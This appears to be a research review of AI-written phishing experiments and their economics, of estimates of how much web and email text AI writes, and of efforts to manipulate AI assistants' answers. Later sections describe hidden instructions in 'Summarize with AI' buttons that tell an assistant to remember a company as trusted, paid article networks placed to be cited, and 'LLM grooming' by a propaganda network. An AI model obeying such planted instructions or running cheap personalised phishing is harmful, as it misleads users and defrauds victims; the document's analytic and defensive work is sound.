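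"Human expert" also meant something different in the two studies. The researcher in Braunschweig wrote to each person individually. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join a cross-disciplinary research project, and changed little more than the name. The AI's emails mentioned each recipient's interests and work. Their study therefore compared a good template with individual tailoring, so it doesn't show that AI tailors emails as well as a person does. In 11 of the 24 human-written emails, the link also mistakenly extended over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, but the numbers are too small to show whether the mistake led more people to click.

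The click rates were much higher than in Braunschweig, probably in part because the participants differed. These participants had signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails" and told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which helped the AI find the right person online. The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered, and they had received a warning about phishing. Neither study's click rates can be generalized to the public.

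Both experiments used models that are now old. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and the Braunschweig emails came from a 14-billion-parameter model that can run on a single graphics processor. In a small trial, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models did. They treat the human's 24.2% as an upper bound for more advanced models, but that result came from one researcher working for seven minutes per target, which is hardly the limit of what is possible. A current model can spend far longer on each person, and no experiment here has tested how much that would help.

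Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing on older people, whom fraudsters often target. They sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from two Californian seniors' organisations, and 12 people clicked. That is 11% of the people (with an interval from about 7% to 18%) but only 4.5% of the emails, since most people received more than one. The per-email figure is the one comparable to the click rates from Braunschweig. Heiding and Lermen call these 12 people "compromised", although they had only opened a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam. The study included no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people but not whether they do so better than human-written ones.

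The figures people quote most often for AI overtaking humans at phishing come from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports three rounds of tests on its customers' staff. In 2023, the AI's emails got clicks from 2.9% of users and the human experts' from 4.2%, so the AI did 31% worse. By November 2024 the gap had narrowed to 2.1% against 2.3%, and in March 2025 the AI did 24% better, with 2.78% against 2.25%.

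AI improved steadily relative to human experts, but not in absolute terms. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the rate for human-written emails almost halved, while the AI's rate never returned to its 2023 level. Much of the AI's relative gain came from users getting better at spotting the human experts' emails. The last two rounds are better evidence of progress, because the AI's rate rose by a third in a few months while the humans' barely moved. However, one of the AI's tasks was to improve emails that humans had written, and Hoxhunt does not report that task separately. The company also changed its method after 2023, from single ChatGPT prompts to a purpose-built agent, which it now sells. The series is best read as a vendor's account of when its own product began to outperform human experts.

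### What a click costs

The human in Braunschweig got a much higher click rate than the AI, but spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails that produced 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The AI needed about 45 seconds of computing per email and almost no labour once the system was running. Czybik and colleagues estimate that preparing 4,010 emails cost $20 for web searches and $100 for renting a processor, or $0.03 per email. At one click for every ten emails sent, that is $0.30 per click. Elsewhere they give a budget of $150 for the 3,310 emails they sent, which would be about $0.045 per email and $0.45 per click.

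To compare this with the human's cost, Heiding and colleagues use hourly wages of $34.55 for the United States and $2.25 for the world average. At those wages, 29 minutes of the human's time costs about $16.80 or $1.10. Even at the lower wage, the human's clicks cost more than twice as much as the AI's.

Phishing emails with a lower click rate can be the larger threat when targets are plentiful. Suppose a criminal has 10,000 suitable addresses and can pay one skilled writer for a 40-hour week. The writer gets through 343 of them and collects about 80 clicks. An AI system like the one in Braunschweig gets through all 10,000 in a little over five days on one processor, for $300 to $450, and collects about 1,000 clicks. Each of its emails is less than half as likely to work, but the campaign gets roughly twelve times as many clicks. An attacker who wants one particular finance director gains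 nothing from volume and would do better with the skilled writer.

The criminal's third option is to send everyone the same email. In Braunschweig, 32 of the 600 generic emails sent to people with public information got a click. At that rate, 10,000 generic emails would get about 530 clicks at almost no cost. AI personalisation would then add about 460 clicks, at between 65 cents and a dollar each. That gain is cheap, but it's much smaller than the difference between 1,000 clicks and 80. The generic email is the right baseline for mass phishers because they weren't writing to each victim by hand before.

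Whether a phishing campaign is profitable depends on how many clicks lead to a paying victim, and Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of that. They instead used conversion rates from online marketing, with a median of 2.35%, and assumed a gain of $136 per victim. At the median rate, it takes about 43 clicks to get one paying victim. Getting those clicks would cost $13 to $19 with the Braunschweig system. A human writer would need about 21 hours, worth roughly $715 at American wages or $47 at the world average, so at American wages only the automated emails would make money. The marketing rates are only a stand-in, because someone who clicks a fake conference link may behave very differently from a shopper.

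Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. That estimate is weak because their model assumes 30 minutes of labour for every human expert email, although everyone in the experiment's human expert group received the same text. Without labour costs, and at the median conversion rate, their figures give about $1.72 per recipient for the experts' email and $1.67 for the AI's. They note that an invitation written for researchers would probably fail with a more varied audience, and the AI's advantage should be larger there. They also count the cost of building the system, about 260 hours of work or $16,120, and calculate that an attacker would need between 2,832 and 45,860 targets to recover it, depending on the conversion rate.

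### What a simulation leaves out

A simulated campaign differs from a real one in ways that bias the click rate, some upwards and some downwards.

Switching off the spam filter raises the measured rate, because people see messages that the filter might have stopped. The university in Braunschweig let the training emails past its filter, but the bias was probably small, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the team tested it on them. The bias would probably be larger in a longer campaign. Czybik and colleagues reused sender names, and they note that a filter could have learned to spot them.

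Heiding and colleagues left email filters on, which is more realistic, but they dropped the control emails that filters blocked in pilot tests. No filter blocked an AI-written email. Because the comparison covers only emails that arrived, it overstates how well ordinary spam works and understates what the AI would add in practice.

Warnings, by contrast, reduce clicks. A week before the first phishing email, the Braunschweig staff received training material and were told to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. The university's regular phishing training probably had less effect than the warning. In the healthcare trial by Ho and colleagues, training given to people after they clicked on a simulated email cut failures by only 1.7% on average. Simulations also usually stop after one email,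 before any conversation with the victim.

BIFOLD argues in its press release that the true effect is probably larger than the experiment found, because staff had warnings and training and the models were simple. The argument about the models is sound, since better ones would improve only the AI's personalised emails. Without the warnings and training, staff would probably have clicked more often, but personalisation wouldn't necessarily have made a larger difference. A warning makes people more careful with every email, but probably most careful with the familiar password request. If so, it lowered the click rate for the generic email most and made personalisation look more effective than it would in an office without warnings.

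The largest upward bias comes from counting clicks as successes. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. People clicked on 12.47% of the 192,840 emails, but in the campaigns that tracked it, 2.99% of emails led to someone submitting login details. That is about a quarter of the click rate, though the comparison is rough because the two rates cover different sets of campaigns. If the same ratio held in Braunschweig, the 330 clicks on the AI's emails would have led to about 80 passwords, and some of those would have been useless wherever the university asked for a second proof of identity.

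That quarter may not apply equally to every kind of email. Someone who clicks on a password-reset link expects to type a password, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation expects to read about a conference and may leave when the page asks for a login. In the Braunschweig follow-up survey, the few people who explained why they had clicked on personalised AI emails gave curiosity as their main reason. If curious readers are less likely to hand over a password, the advantage of personalisation would shrink after the click and could even disappear. An experiment could test this by sending both kinds of email with links to a fake login page and recording who tries to log in, without storing what they type.

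## Estimating how much text on the web and in email is written by AI

The phishing experiments measured how well AI-written emails work on recipients, but not how many real attackers use AI or how much of the text in circulation comes from a model. Researchers have tried to measure that share in prevalence studies, but their estimates for the web range from a tenth to a half.

An estimate of how much text is AI-written depends on the population, unit and detector that researchers choose. The population is the set of texts that they sample from, such as all the pages in a web archive or all the emails a filter caught. The unit is what they count, such as a page, an article or a whole website. The detector is the program that labels each text, together with the score at which a text counts as AI-written.

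The choice of unit alone can determine whether AI text looks common or rare. If a newspaper site has 9,000 pages written by human reporters and nine small sites each have 100 pages written by AI, then AI wrote 90% of the sites but only about 9% of the pages.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Researchers don't know whether a person or a model wrote most web pages, so they test detectors on text whose origin they do know. To measure false positives, they run the detector on pages published before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Very few people published text from language models before then, so nearly every page it flags is a false positive. To measure the detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches, they have models write new texts and count how many it flags.

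*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used two detectors, each set to flag at most 1% of articles from before March 2022. Of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, one detector flagged 156 and the other 96, with 45 in common. Of the older articles, they flagged 39 and 31, with none in common. The two detectors made different mistakes, so an article that both flag is much more likely to be AI-written than an article that only one flags.

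The study estimated that 4.36% of the new articles had significant AI-written content, which is what remains of the first detector's 5.36% after subtracting 1% for false positives. Subtraction alone ignores the AI-written texts that the detector misses. If *p* is the true share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the detector flags *d* of the AI-written texts and *f* of the others:

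observed share = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The formula's accuracy depends on its two rates, which must hold for the texts under study as well as for the test texts.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a public archive. They used Open Pangram, a freely available detector, to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and treated a score of 0.2 or more as a sign that AI had written or substantially edited the page. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that score.

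The detector flagged about 1% in the samples from before ChatGPT. Pew doesn't give a detection rate. If the detector caught all AI text, the true share in July 2026 would be (10 − 1) / (100 − 1), or 9.1%. If it caught 72%, the true share would be 12.7%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the 72% rate for the same detector on a standard set of English test texts, though with a different cut-off score. Either way, "one in ten" is roughly right for the AI text the detector can recognise.

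The correction matters far more for university and government sites. In 2026 the detector flagged 1.03% of .edu pages and 0.76% of .gov pages. With a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 0.04% for .edu and slightly less than zero for .gov, so the true shares could be close to zero. This assumes that the detector's error rate is the same on these sites as on the rest of the web and hasn't changed since 2022.

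The first half of that assumption looks wrong. In 2021 and 2022 the detector flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages and 0.3% of .gov pages. Using those as the false positive rates, with a detection rate of 72%, the formula gives an estimate of about 0.7% AI-written pages for .edu and 0.6% for .gov. The .gov estimate rests on about five flagged pages out of 669, which could easily be chance. But the detector flagged about 30 of 1,918 .gov pages in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 5 of 1,526 in 2021 and 2022, and that increase is hard to explain by chance. Government sites probably have some AI-written text, though very little by this measure.

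Visokay and colleagues found more AI-written text. They analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and built a statistical model that corrects for false positives and misses together, with separate false positive rates for different kinds of page. Separate rates were necessary because, on pages from before 2022, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To confirm that these flags were mistakes, the team ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

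They estimate that 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Some of this is probably leftover error, because the same model puts the .gov share at about 1.8% in December 2021, when there was hardly any AI text. The increase since then, 4.9 percentage points for .edu and 4.0 for .gov, is a safer guide. Pew's 2026 sample alone is consistent with a share near zero on government sites, but this larger study makes that unlikely. Both studies found far lower shares on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites.

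### Why the published figures differ

Three other studies looked at new material instead of everything in an archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, estimates that AI writes half of new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) searched for sites whose prose is mostly machine-generated.

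| Study | Unit | Date | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | English pages of any age | July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 10% |
| Pew | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | Any AI writing or editing, after correction | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | Any AI writing or assistance | 35% |
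| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | More than half AI | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived that year | January to July 2026 | Most of the site's prose | 21% |

The age of the pages explains most of the gap between Pew's two figures. A page from 2015 can't be AI-written unless someone has since rewritten it, and a web archive contains many old pages. If none of the old pages and 35% of the new ones are AI-written, an overall share of 10% means a little over a quarter of the archive is new. This is only a rough check, because 10 to 15% of pages have a publication date. Those that do are more likely to be news stories and blog posts than shop listings, and may contain more or less AI text than undated pages.

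The 35% from Dolezal and colleagues matches Pew's figure for recent pages, and Pew cites the match as support. The match is weaker support than it looks, because two studies with different units and dates can reach the same number partly by coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues took one page from each site in the Internet Archive and ran a detector on the page's longest paragraph, so a hobby blog counted as much as a national newspaper. Their data also stop more than a year before Pew's, and AI use kept growing in between.

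Differences in date and threshold don't explain why Graphite's figure is higher. It had reached 49.6% by the first quarter of 2025, when Dolezal and colleagues were finding around a third. Graphite also used a stricter threshold, counting only articles that were mostly AI-written, which should have lowered its figure. At this level, correcting for the average error rates Graphite measured for its three detectors only lowers the figure from 49.9% to 49.6%.

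The estimate also depends on what is counted. Graphite counted only pages that were articles or lists and had a tag identifying them as articles to search engines, a kind of page that marketers publish a lot. It counted every article, so a site that publishes thousands of them influenced the result far more than it would have in a sample of one page per site. He and Govindan found that established sites that had switched to machine text had a median of 2.3 times as many new pages archived after ChatGPT as before, while the median for other sites was 0.7 times.

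The hardest gap to explain is between the estimates from Pew and from Visokay and colleagues, who used the same archive and the same detector a month apart. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages only in English, more than three times Pew's 10%. Their estimate falls to about 28% if it includes pages that mix English with another language, as Pew's sample may have done. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of everything Common Crawl had captured, while Pew mentions no such minimum. If Pew's sample included all those short pages and the detector flagged none of them, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues would be about 16%, not far above Pew's result of 12.7% after adjusting for a detection rate of 72%.

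This explanation for the difference is a guess, but it shows that a rule about short pages can affect an estimate more than any property of the detector. The two teams also used different cut-off scores and extracted text from pages differently. Visokay and colleagues' interval for their overall figure, 22.9% to 24.4%, is therefore much too narrow to indicate how far another reasonable study might differ.

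Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. A steady share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages, because new pages contain more AI text than old ones, but it doesn't explain why the rise sped up. Either people are publishing more, or AI has spread to pages that aren't articles.

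An apparent plateau can also appear because a detector misses text from newer AI tools. He and Govindan ran Binoculars, an open detector, on 15 pages from each site and combined the scores, which wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. Their method classified 2.0% of sites first archived in late 2022 as machine-made, compared with 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and 20.9% in the first half of 2026. But it caught none of the 67 sites they built in September 2026 with an up-to-date commercial website builder, and it also missed sites they generated with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

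The drop may not be real, because the detection rate *d* in the formula had collapsed for text from new models. If only half of the machine-made sites in 2026 came from models that the detector recognises, the true share would be about 42%. He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds. A commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small test that included the new sites, but they calculate that running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

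### How much spam and phishing is AI-written

The best academic estimate for email comes from the research behind Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago analysed unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda, a security company, had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They ran three detectors, checked them against emails from before ChatGPT and emails they had generated themselves, and reported the results of the most precise one.

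By April 2025, AI had written about 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise emails, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks a senior employee for a payment. We would expect this gap if attackers use AI mainly to produce large numbers of emails.

The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but they didn't put more pressure on the reader. Some spam emails were reworded copies of one message, perhaps to test which version got past filters. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails "rather than altering attack strategies."

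Most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, and the data include only emails the company detected. If AI-written emails get past filters more often, the true shares are higher. The figures are also 20 months old, and neither covers ordinary phishing of the kind the field experiments tested.

Summaries have blurred the distinction between spam and business email compromise. According to OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an incident database entry whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, AI now generates over half of "all spam and malicious emails". For the two categories combined, that would be true only if business email compromise made up less than about 3% of the total. The proportion may well be that low, since spammers send in bulk, but few readers would guess from the summary that AI generated about one in seven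 of the more dangerous business email compromise messages.

Security vendors quote higher numbers. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports that the software company Kaseya cited industry research putting the figure for phishing at 83%. That number can't be compared with the 51% or the 14% without knowing the population, unit and detector behind it, so the academic estimate deserves more weight.

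To measure uplift from AI, researchers would need to know how many spam emails are sent and how often they succeed, as well as what share AI wrote. Even a perfect figure for that share wouldn't be enough, because a spammer who replaces a million copies of a clumsy template with a million polished AI-written emails raises the share without sending any more spam.

### AI-written, low-quality and malicious text

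Reports on AI text often treat AI-written, worthless and fraudulent text as the same thing, but text can be any one of these without being the others. A plumber who has a model describe his services has published AI-written text that may be accurate and useful. People wrote worthless articles to attract search traffic long before ChatGPT, and a human fraudster can write a flawless phishing email.

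He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of the machine-made sites in their archive sample and 59.9% of the others. Many of the machine-made sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as heating contractors and clinics. But 18 other sites sent their advertising income to the same account. Together they had published more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to one invented author. Another 32 near-identical sites linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings, and a detector gives them the same label as a clinic's machine-made site.

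The evidence on quality is mixed. New Wikipedia articles that detectors flagged as AI-written had fewer references and fewer links to other articles. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were more alike in meaning than human-written ones and much more often cheerful. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread, although most Americans in their survey believed that AI was bringing them more false information.

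To test accuracy, the researchers had a model pick out up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 fact-checkers then looked for evidence. For each month, the researchers compared the share of false claims with the amount of AI text. False claims were slightly less common in months with more AI text, but this could easily be due to chance (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27).

This test could have missed a real decline in accuracy. Each fact-checker handled five articles, so the test covered at most 250, or seven or eight a month. With so few articles, a few inaccurate ones can change a month's result. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.5 to 0.2, so a strong link between AI text and errors is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. The researchers also compared months rather than AI-written and human-written pages, although they had the labels to compare the pages directly.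 Their result is a good reason not to assume that AI text has made the web less accurate, but it is too weak to rule that out.

### What people see

Counting published pages gives an article that nobody opens the same weight as one that a million people read. Graphite says its own separate study found that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. It did not measure traffic, but it suspects that these articles get less than human-written ones. Graphite advises clients on how to rank in search, so it has an interest in the subject, but the claim is plausible because search engines try to filter out mass-produced pages.

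Bing doesn't seem to have filtered out mostly machine-written sites very well. In 2025, He and Govindan gave it 10,000 how-to questions taken from the titles of wikiHow articles. For 43.8% of them, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site. The median rank of these sites was 12, compared with 11 for the others, so Bing hardly ranked them lower.

The 43.8% is the share of questions with at least one machine-written site among their ten results, not the share of all results. If such sites were scattered at random, they would need to make up only about 6% of results to produce that figure. Their true share is probably higher, because the researchers could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that Bing returned and had to treat the rest as human-written. Among the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. How-to questions also attract a lot of this material,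 so a search for a bank or a court ruling would probably turn up less. These rankings can't show whether anyone writes such pages to influence AI assistants.

Links between sites offer another rough measure of how much AI text readers see. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The highest group contained a few hundred sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 11.6% of their pages had AI text in August 2026. In the lowest group, made up of small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, the share was 27.5%. Averaged over all the snapshots since 2019, the top group held only 4% of pages, but someone clicking links at random would have spent 30% of their time there. Such a reader would therefore find AI text on a smaller share of pages than the overall 24%. People also spend much of their time on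 social media, which these studies mostly leave out because Common Crawl can't reach many of the platforms and detectors are unreliable on short posts.

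## Detecting manipulation of search results and AI answers

Anyone who can get pages into an AI assistant's web search results can influence its answer, and companies openly sell this service as generative engine optimisation (GEO). Search manipulation uses deception or concealment to change what a search engine shows or an assistant answers. GEO and search manipulation overlap, and manipulation is hard to measure mostly because the two are hard to tell apart.

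### Where promotion ends

Some cases are easy to classify. Amazon advises sellers on how its shopping assistant interprets product information so that they can write better listings. The seller's name is on the listing, and shoppers know it is an advertisement. At the other extreme, Chinese national television showed in March 2026 how a paid service got major AI assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist.

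Three criteria could separate these cases: deception, concealment and coordination. Deception is the most obvious, but it misses many cases. A paid article that ranks one brand of liver pills first may contain only accurate sentences and still mislead readers who take it for an independent review. Concealment covers that case. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable, so an unlabelled article promoting a product in China is covert advertising even if it is accurate.

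Researchers look for coordination because it leaves traces that outsiders can measure, such as copied titles and matching dates, while payment and intent usually leave none. But coordination is a poor test of wrongdoing. Fifty clinics that publish the same vaccination advice under their own names are coordinating but doing nothing wrong, and a single company can hide an instruction to an AI assistant behind a button on its website without coordinating with anyone. After finding coordination, researchers still have to argue separately that the publishers are hiding something or lying.

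### Following the accounts

Some manipulation can be detected only by comparing accounts. Someone who reads one buyer's guide to liver-support tablets can't tell that 176 accounts have published 448 articles under almost the same title. Checking whether an assistant quoted the guide correctly wouldn't reveal this either, because the quotation would be accurate.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, made that comparison on three Chinese content platforms. Their method relies on the one thing that a paid article can't leave out, the client's name. They bought two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor, which gave them accounts that they knew published paid material. From there they repeated four steps:

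1. Collect an account's articles and have a language model pick out the little-known brands they promote.
2. Search the platform for those names and list every account that has one in a title.
3. Accept an account if it promotes several clients, shares near-identical titles with another account, or posts about a client within a day of at least two others.
4. Start again from the accepted accounts, until the searches find few new ones.

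The search found 3,755 accounts, and the team collected articles from 2,016 of them. After excluding 31 genuine news outlets, the team counted 466,357 paid placements by the remaining 1,985 accounts. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles can't have been meant mainly for followers.

Both totals are estimates. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title, and the team classified the rest from their wording or the account's history. In a check of 72 accounts, the precision of the rule for accepting accounts (the share of accepted accounts that belonged in the network) was 92.3%. Accepting every account would have given 90.3%, because 65 of the 72 belonged. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven that didn't. Seven accounts are too few for a reliable error rate, but the network could be noticeably smaller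 than 3,755 accounts. It could also be larger, since the team estimates that it found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that its searches could reach.

The timing of the posts is stronger evidence of coordination. For the typical client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when one account promoted the client, another account did too. When the researchers shifted each account's calendar at random, the figure fell to 29.4%. The overlap was larger than chance would explain for 98 of 175 clients, compared with about nine expected by chance alone. A product launch would hardly explain the 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that copied each other's titles, typically within 32 minutes, though it could make unrelated agencies post in the same weeks. None of this identifies who runs the accounts, and a client may not know how its agency distributes the articles.

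### From the articles to the answers

In October 2026 the team put ten questions, mostly about which brand or service to choose, to nine assistants. For nine of the questions, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the team could retrieve. Network accounts had written 4.5% of these pages. Adding pages with a matching title or byline, which are mostly copies on other sites, raises the share to 7.2%. Adding every page that names the client raises it to 20%, but this figure includes genuine reviews.

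The assistants differed widely. Baidu's Wenxin took 18% of its pages directly from network accounts, mainly on a platform that Baidu owns. ChatGPT took none, even counting copies. The study attributes 16% of ChatGPT's pages to the network at the loosest level, but those pages only name a client. Tang and colleagues conclude that all nine assistants cite pages attributable to the network, but the evidence is good for only eight. They queried ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs running older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also modelled the questions on the network's own titles, so the percentages are weak evidence about shopping questions in general.

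An assistant can cite a page without following its advice. In a second test with 14 questions and 334 answers, the assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. Nobody recorded how often assistants named the clients before the campaigns began, so the study can't show whether the campaigns helped these little-known brands.

Other results make the effect harder to judge. Assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of the others. The articles may explain this difference, but popular brands may also appear more often in both the cited pages and the answers. In a separate probe of 40 clients, the number of articles had no relation to how often assistants named the client. Assistants named clients in at least 79% of answers in some categories, such as exam preparation, and in at most 17% in others,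 such as cat food, but the team could not tell why.

The television demonstration is better evidence that placement can work, because no assistant would recommend a nonexistent product without placed material about it. But a single broadcast can't show how often such attempts succeed. The network had also published articles defending a stock-advice firm, yet 19 of 25 assistant answers about the firm still mentioned its regulatory penalty.

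### Classifying the page

Mapping a network requires a purchase, a long crawl and a platform with searchable accounts. A program that recognises optimised text could scan any page, but publishers can change their style. After the March broadcast used ranked lists as its example, their share of the network's placements on Bilibili fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026.

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on texts whose history they knew. They collected 400 human-written pages from before October 2022 and had language models polish or rewrite them without optimising them. They then applied eight families of optimisation methods to both the human and AI versions. The benchmark contains 3,200 texts, 2,000 of them optimised.

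Existing detectors often confused optimised text with AI-written text. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, did well overall, but its false positive rate was 77 percentage points higher on AI-written pages than on human-written ones. To avoid this, the researchers used pairs of texts to train their classifier to raise its score when someone optimised a text and keep it the same when a model only polished it.

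The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.944. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, and its maximum is 1. Labelling every text as optimised would have scored 0.770, because most of the test texts were optimised. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the unoptimised AI-written texts, compared with under 1% of the human-written ones.

The team then ran the classifier on pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898 of 10,095 pages, or 8.90%, with a confidence interval from 8.4% to 9.5%. That interval leaves out the classifier's own mistakes, and the two tests of the classifier give quite different corrections for them:

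| Test used for the correction | False positive rate | Corrected share of optimised pages | Flagged pages that are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 281 unoptimised human-written pages | 1.1% (3 pages) | 8.9% | About 1 in 9 |
| 360 unoptimised texts, a third of them AI-written | 4.4% (16 texts) | 5.1% | Almost half |

In the first row, the false positives and missed pages happen to cancel out. The second row is probably closer to today's web, where Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages contain AI text. A range of 5% to 9% is a fairer estimate of the share than 8.90%.

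The flagged share rose from 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those last modified in 2026, though only a fifth of all the pages gave a usable date. Some of this rise may be false positives, because the classifier makes more mistakes on AI-written text, which was spreading over the same period. But even if the AI-written share of these pages had grown from zero to half, the extra false positives would add only about five percentage points, so some of the rise is probably real.

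Even when the classifier correctly flags a page as optimised, that isn't evidence of manipulation. It flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages and none of 613 Wikipedia pages, which is what we would expect if it detects ordinary marketing. Chu and colleagues rated 69% of the citations on flagged pages as hard to verify, usually because the cited site had little editorial oversight. They didn't rate citations on unflagged pages, so we can't tell whether optimised pages cite worse sources than other pages do.

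Flagged pages made up a slightly larger share of Gemini's results than of Google Search's, by 1.4 percentage points when each query counts equally (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The search data came from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which found that the two systems mostly return different pages. On average, only 16% of the pages that either system returned for a query appeared in both lists. An audit of ordinary search results therefore can't replace an audit of AI answers.

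### Counting attempts in email traffic

Companies can also try to influence an assistant through its memory rather than its search results. Many assistants remember a user's preferences between conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request also included an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

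Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. By the criteria above, they were manipulating assistants even if they made no false claims, because they hid the instruction from the person who clicked.

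The study counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in its own Copilot. Microsoft also didn't report how many links it had examined, so there is little support for its view that the practice is "already widespread". The study could also have missed buttons on pages that nobody emailed. Researchers could test for success fairly simply by clicking the button from half of a set of new accounts, then asking the assistant for recommendations from every account a week later.

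### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known argument about manipulated AI answers concerns Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued in March 2025 that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This is called "LLM grooming", and it could work through training data or through pages that an assistant looks up. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a developer filtering the network out of its training data for this reason.

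NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that a Russian fake news network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the other 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure a month later. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 yes-or-no questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, collecting 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

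The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, audited 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). About 18% cited a source tied to the Russian state, including the broadcaster RT. Only two links in the audit led to Pravda.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
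|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Questions | About 15 false stories from the network | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on well-known claims, five on obscure ones | 15, from neutral to heavily slanted |
| What counts | Repeating the false story | Supporting the false claim; citing Pravda | Citing any source tied to the Russian state |
| Result | 33.5% | 5%; 8% | 18% |

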